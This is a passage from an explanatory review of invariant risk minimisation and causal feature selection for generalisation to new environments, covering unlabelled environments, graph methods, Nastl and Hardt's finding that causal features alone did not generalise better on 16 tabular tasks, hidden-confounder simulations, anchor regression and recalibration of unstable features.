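Shape is stable in the first pair and colour is stable in the second. But pooling the two environments in each pair and discarding the environment labels gives the same data for both pairs. In that data, shape is wrong 25% of the time, colour is wrong 15% of the time, and the errors are independent. An algorithm given only the pooled data must give the same answer for both pairs, so it is wrong for one of them.

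Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that learning invariant features when environments are unlabelled is impossible in general without further information or assumptions. Their method, ZIN, infers the environments from extra variables, such as the time or place of each observation. These variables must reveal changes in the spurious features without making the stable features look unstable. The year of a photograph might work if backgrounds have changed over time, but not if the annotators' rules also changed.

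Inferred groups can also make model selection unreliable on real images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used groups to choose among corrected models on a dataset of follicle images. With the true group labels, the model with the best validation score also had the best test score, although this relation was fragile. With groups inferred by a method called SpRAy, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. The inferred groups seemed to differ roughly in follicle size, so SpRAy may have found a different correlation from the one the researchers wanted to remove.

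### Recommendations and graphs

Recommendation data is already divided into environments, because shops record different kinds of behaviour, such as viewing and buying. *RMBRec* (2026) adds three variants of IRM to a recommendation model, and all three substantially beat the same model without an invariance penalty. This supports using some invariance penalty, but it doesn't show that IRM's definition of invariance is responsible for the improvement, since one variant penalises differences in risk, as V-REx does.

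Researchers who work with graphs are looking for replacements for IRM. A graph is a set of linked nodes, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the task might be to predict whether the molecule is toxic. According to Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, most methods for handling new environments look for the part of the graph that causes the label, typically with IRM. IRM needs environment labels, which are expensive, and artificial ones have the problems just described.

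Qiu and colleagues instead propose that the causal part of a graph varies less between environments than the rest, as when a few groups of atoms determine a property in many otherwise different molecules. To estimate variation without environment labels, they use the norm of a network's representation, roughly the overall size of its internal activations. Both the norm and accuracy fell when they randomly rewired more of a graph's links. They therefore look for a part of the graph that predicts the label and produces a large norm. They report that this method beats the best earlier methods on two widely used benchmarks.

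The claim that the least variable part of the input causes the label is an assumption about the data, although it is presented as a theorem. A ring of carbon atoms that occurs in every molecule doesn't vary, but it need not affect toxicity. A toxic group may be common in one laboratory's collection and rare in another's, while having the same effect in both. IRM could keep that group because its relation to the label is stable, whereas a method that selects the least variable part might discard it.

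## Whether causal features generalise better than all features

IRM and similar methods assume that a predictor based on the causes of the label will generalise better to new environments. This is hard to test directly on photographs, because nobody can say which pixels are causes. In tabular data about people, however, the columns have names such as age and education, so researchers can pick out the likely causes by hand and check how well they predict the label.

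Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared predictions from causes alone with predictions from all features in 16 yes-or-no tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has two environments, a training domain and a new domain. One task is to predict whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes, with white respondents used for training and everyone else for testing. Another is to predict whether a worker earns more than $56,000, with New England held out for testing. In all 16 tasks, the causes alone predicted no better in the new domain than all the features together.

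### How they sorted the features

Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and, for the intensive-care data, a doctor. They used these groups:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones, plus features that may affect the label or that affect it and also respond to it.
- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the label.
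- Other features have no clear causal link to the label.

The diabetes data have 25 features. Four count as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal group has 17 features, made up of these four and 13 others. The others include weight, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change because people act on a diagnosis. Six features are anticausal, such as high blood pressure and past strokes. The remaining two are the respondent's state and the year of the survey.

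They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose the settings using data from the training domain only.

### What they found

Using all features gave the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the training domain and the new one. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones in every task, again within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

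Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the old domain to the new one with all features than with causal features. The drop was smaller with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the models again predicted the more common label.

In the five tasks that had anticausal features, models that used only those features did no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

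The gaps vary a lot in size. In Nastl and Hardt's plots for diabetes and unemployment, all results in the new domain, from a constant guess to the best model, fall within roughly one percentage point of each other. The range is about two points for hospital mortality and 20 for income.

Reddy and colleagues later used the same groups of features on some of the same datasets. The table gives average accuracy in the new domains. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and Group DRO trains a model to reduce its error on the group where it does worst.

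| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, switching from the causal to the arguably causal features added 6.8 points, and switching to all features added only 0.3 more. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all features. These averages come from random settings rather than tuned ones, so the small differences mean little. But the averages suggest that most of the benefit of using all features comes from features that may well be causes.

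Methods designed to find causes didn't help. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM, V-REx and three related methods on eight tasks, and none of them beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP returned causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences, returned causes in four of 14. The only cause it returned for diabetes was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt class as an effect.

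### Objections to the sorting

Nastl and Hardt checked whether a single mistake in sorting the features could explain their results, by removing causal features one at a time and adding other features to the arguably causal ones. They also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, and found subsets that clearly beat the full set in only one. That task was to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly, and those subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support the claim that causal features generalise better.

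These checks don't address the more basic problem that the conservative lists leave out many causes. The four causal features for income are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are left out as only arguably causal, because income can also affect them. But the proofs that causal predictors are stable require all the direct causes. Place of birth probably affects income mostly through schooling and jobs, and this link can differ between regions even if employers everywhere pay the same for the same work. Nastl and Hardt accept that their lists are approximations, and say they are challenging how realistic the theory's assumptions are, not the theory itself.

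Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. Many of the features with the largest changes were ones that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth when predicting income. Many non-causal features hardly changed at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were misclassified or hidden confounders were present. They find it unsurprising that the stable non-causal features helped.

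The second explanation is more convincing than the first, because a true cause can look unstable when we examine it alone. Suppose Y := A + B, where A and B have the same variance. If A and B are unrelated in one region, the slope of Y on A is 1. If their correlation is 0.5 in another region, the slope is 1.5, although the equation for Y is the same in both. Only the relation between Y and all its causes together has to be stable.

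Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all features did better. When s changed to −1, the model with only x did better.

Suppose the noise has variance 1, x and r are independent with mean zero, and r contributes variance B to y in training. With unlimited training data, the test error is 1 + (1 − s)²B with all features and 1 + s²B with x alone. These are equal at s = ½, so the extra features help until their link to the label has lost half its strength. However, r appears in the equation for y, so on the usual reading it is a cause of y. The simulation therefore shows that unstable features are harmful, but it doesn't show that non-causal features are.

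Nastl and Hardt's own explanation is that if every domain is a reweighted version of every other, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is right if the weights depend only on the inputs, but label shift is also a reweighting, and it can change the best guess for a given input. In the earlier medical test example, illness is the best guess after a positive result when prevalence is 50%, but not when it is 5%.

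Two papers report better results when causal ideas guide feature selection. *CAFE* (2026) constructs new features using an approximate causal graph as a loose guide. When the inputs were perturbed without changing the underlying mechanisms, its performance fell three to four times less than that of methods based on correlation. On US census data from other states or a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) looks for features that give a low average loss and similar losses in every environment, and reports better predictions under shift than competing methods. But this criterion can also select an effect of the label if the relation between the two stays the same across environments. Neither result shows that a predictor should use only the causes of the label.

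### When a hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all features over causal features alone to hidden confounding. A shift in a hidden confounder U can make both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unstable, so a useful predictor needs some information about U in the new environment.

Their simulations use equations that we can read as a story about a drug. U is how ill a patient is, X is the dose and Y is the patient's later health, all measured relative to some average:

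- X := 0.3U + noise
- Y := X − 2U + noise

Sicker patients get higher doses. Each extra unit of the dose X raises the health outcome Y by 1, but the illness does more harm than the drug does good. The severity of illness, U, is unrecorded and averages −2 in one training hospital and 2 in the other.

Suppose that U and both noise terms have variance 1 within each hospital. The slope of health on dose is then 0.45 within each hospital. It is below 1 because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. In the pooled data the slope is −1.07, because the hospital with the sicker patients gives higher doses. This reversal of sign is an example of Simpson's paradox.

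The table gives the mean squared error of several rules in the training hospitals and in two new hospitals, one where U averages 0 and one where it averages 4. The noisy reading is U plus further noise with variance 1.

| What the prediction uses | Training | New, average U = 0 | New, average U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, with the pooled slope of −1.07 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| Dose, with its true effect of 1 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
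| Dose and the hospital's average dose | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Dose and a noisy reading of U | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Dose and U itself | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The true effect of the dose is the right number for deciding whether to give more of the drug. As a prediction rule, it does worst in the hospital with the sickest patients, where even the pooled regression, which has the wrong sign, predicts better. A hospital's average dose helps prediction because it indicates how ill the patients are. Using it in a new hospital requires a batch of doses from that hospital, but no health outcomes.

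The noisy reading of U is neither a cause nor an effect of Y, yet including it cuts the error in the last hospital from 37.6 to 5.3. This may be why non-causal features helped in the real tables. For example, Nastl and Hardt found that removing marital status made income predictions worse in the new domain, perhaps because marital status is related to a person's economic circumstances. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, the error also fell as they added proxies for the confounder, up to 20.

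A rule that depends on the environment can also fail. Suppose a new hospital gives every patient one extra unit of the drug. Everyone's health improves by 1, but the rule that uses the average dose predicts a fall of about 5.7, because higher average doses went with sicker patients in the earlier hospitals. The rule is reliable only if doses differ between hospitals for the same reason as before.

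Reddy and colleagues also argue more generally that, under hidden confounding, a model should maximise the information its features give about the label *within* each environment. Their proof has a gap. It assumes that learning the label increases the information the features give about the environment, while learning the features reduces the information the label gives about the environment, or the reverse. These two changes are always equal, by a basic identity of information theory, so they can't have opposite signs and the argument covers only the case where both are zero.

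The evidence that hidden confounders affected the real tables is also limited. Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in eight datasets and found all four in every dataset, but direct changes to how the label arises could produce the same pattern. Their estimates of the change in P(Y|X) are also about 2 for seven of the datasets, although a yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit of information. The drug example shows that confounding can make extra features useful, but not that it explains Nastl and Hardt's results.

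### Varying the share of causes and effects

Ordinary training might do well on tables because most columns are causes of the label. Of the 16 tasks, 11 have no clearly anticausal features. To test this explanation, Reddy and colleagues simulated data with 50 features, each a cause or an effect of the label, and varied the share of causes from none to all.

In these simulations, ordinary methods such as XGBoost generally came closer to the best accuracy than IRM, V-REx and similar methods did, even when many of the features were effects of the label. No single method was best every time, but ordinary training doesn't seem to need a large share of causal features to do well. However, the environments differed in the average of the hidden confounder, not in how the label produced its effects. This is a mild test of predictors that use effects, since a change in that mechanism is the most dangerous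 kind for them.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues published anchor regression, the compromise between ordinary and causal regression mentioned earlier, in 2021. Let r = Y − b·X be the error on one example, and let r̄ be the average error in that example's environment. The method chooses the weights b to minimise

the average of (r − r̄)² + γ × the average of r̄².

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. When γ is above 1, the solution minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those in training and up to √γ times as large. The general method can use other external variables, called anchors, in place of the environment.

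In the drug example, γ = 4 protects against shifts up to twice as large as those in training, including the shift to a hospital where U averages 4. The slope on the dose changes from −1.07 to −3.03. The error in that hospital falls from 37.6 to 27.9, but it rises from 7.2 to 17.9 in the hospital where U averages 0, and from 14.8 to 20.4 in training.

The slope has also moved further from the drug's true effect of 1. When a hidden confounder causes the shifts, protecting a predictor more against them doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the causal one. Anchor regression does much worse here than adding the average dose as an input, because it has to use the same formula for every hospital.

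### Recalibrating the unstable features

Eastwood and colleagues proposed in 2023 to keep the unstable features but relearn how they relate to the label in each new environment. Their method uses predictions from the stable features as provisional labels for unlabelled test data. It then estimates the relation from these labels, correcting for their known error rate.

The test environment of Colored MNIST, where shape is right 75% of the time and colour 10%, shows how this works. Among the red images there, shape indicates the label 1 in 30% of cases. If q is the true share of red images with the label 1, then

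0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.30,

which gives q = 0.10. The method has found, without any test labels, that red now usually means 0. If it combines this with shape, its accuracy is 90%, against 75% for shape alone.

The calculation requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label, which is true in Colored MNIST because the colour depends only on the final label. If the colour copied the shape instead, the shape would indicate 1 for every red image, and the equation would give an impossible q of 1.5. The stable features must also be informative about the label, and their relation to it must be the same in the new environment.

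Reddy and colleagues point out that ERM was still competitive with the method on a medical dataset not designed for this problem. The features in that dataset may not have met the condition, so this result doesn't refute the theory.

### Mild and severe shifts

Defenders of causal prediction, including Machlanski and colleagues, can reply that its guarantee concerns only the worst case, so the shifts in these tables may be too mild to test it.

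Simulations by Nastl and Hardt support this reply. They applied shifts of increasing size to the label, its causes, its effects and the confounders. Models using all features did best, except when a strong shift affected only the effects of the label. In that case, models using only the causes did better.

Some shifts in the real tables were substantial. The accuracy of guessing the same label every time changed by 18 points between the two groups of colleges in one task and by 13 points between schools in another, so the mix of labels must have changed considerably. But the study gives no clear case of a different kind of shift, in which the link between a label and its effects reverses.

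Some practical decisions do involve severe changes. Nastl and Hardt cite a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of dying and could be treated at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this relation would predict well in other hospitals with the same policy. But if doctors used it to send asthma patients home, those patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered the death rate.

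So the reply is reasonable, but it limits what causal prediction can offer. Someone who expects another hospital to treat patients in much the same way has little reason to discard useful features. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets on which these methods perform better.

### What an adaptable agent must learn

A 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt may seem to support the causal side more strongly. It concerns an agent that is told how its environment has changed before it makes a decision. If the agent decides optimally under a wide enough set of changes, we can reconstruct from its decisions the causal model of the variables that affect the outcome. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, we can recover an approximate model. The proof covers almost all problems in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that affect the outcome.

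The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose the agent must guess whether Y is 1 or 0. We tell it that someone will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability p, the best guess is 1 only when qp is above ½. If the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, we can infer that p is 0.8. Repeating this for other variables and interventions recovers the rest of the model.

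A predictor can still use effects of the label as well as its causes, because a causal model includes both and shows when the effects are reliable. In the three-variable example X₁→Y→X₂, suppose the noise in Y has variance 15 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. An agent that knows the model gives the effect X₂ a weight of 0.94. If it learns that the variance of the noise in X₂ has risen to 100, it reduces this weight to 0.13. If it learns that someone has set X₂ by hand, it ignores X₂.

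IRM's fixed predictors can't adjust in this way because they get no information about what has changed. The theorem also requires success under a wide range of interventions, while each of the 16 tables tests a model in a single new domain, where it can do well without having learned which features are causes.
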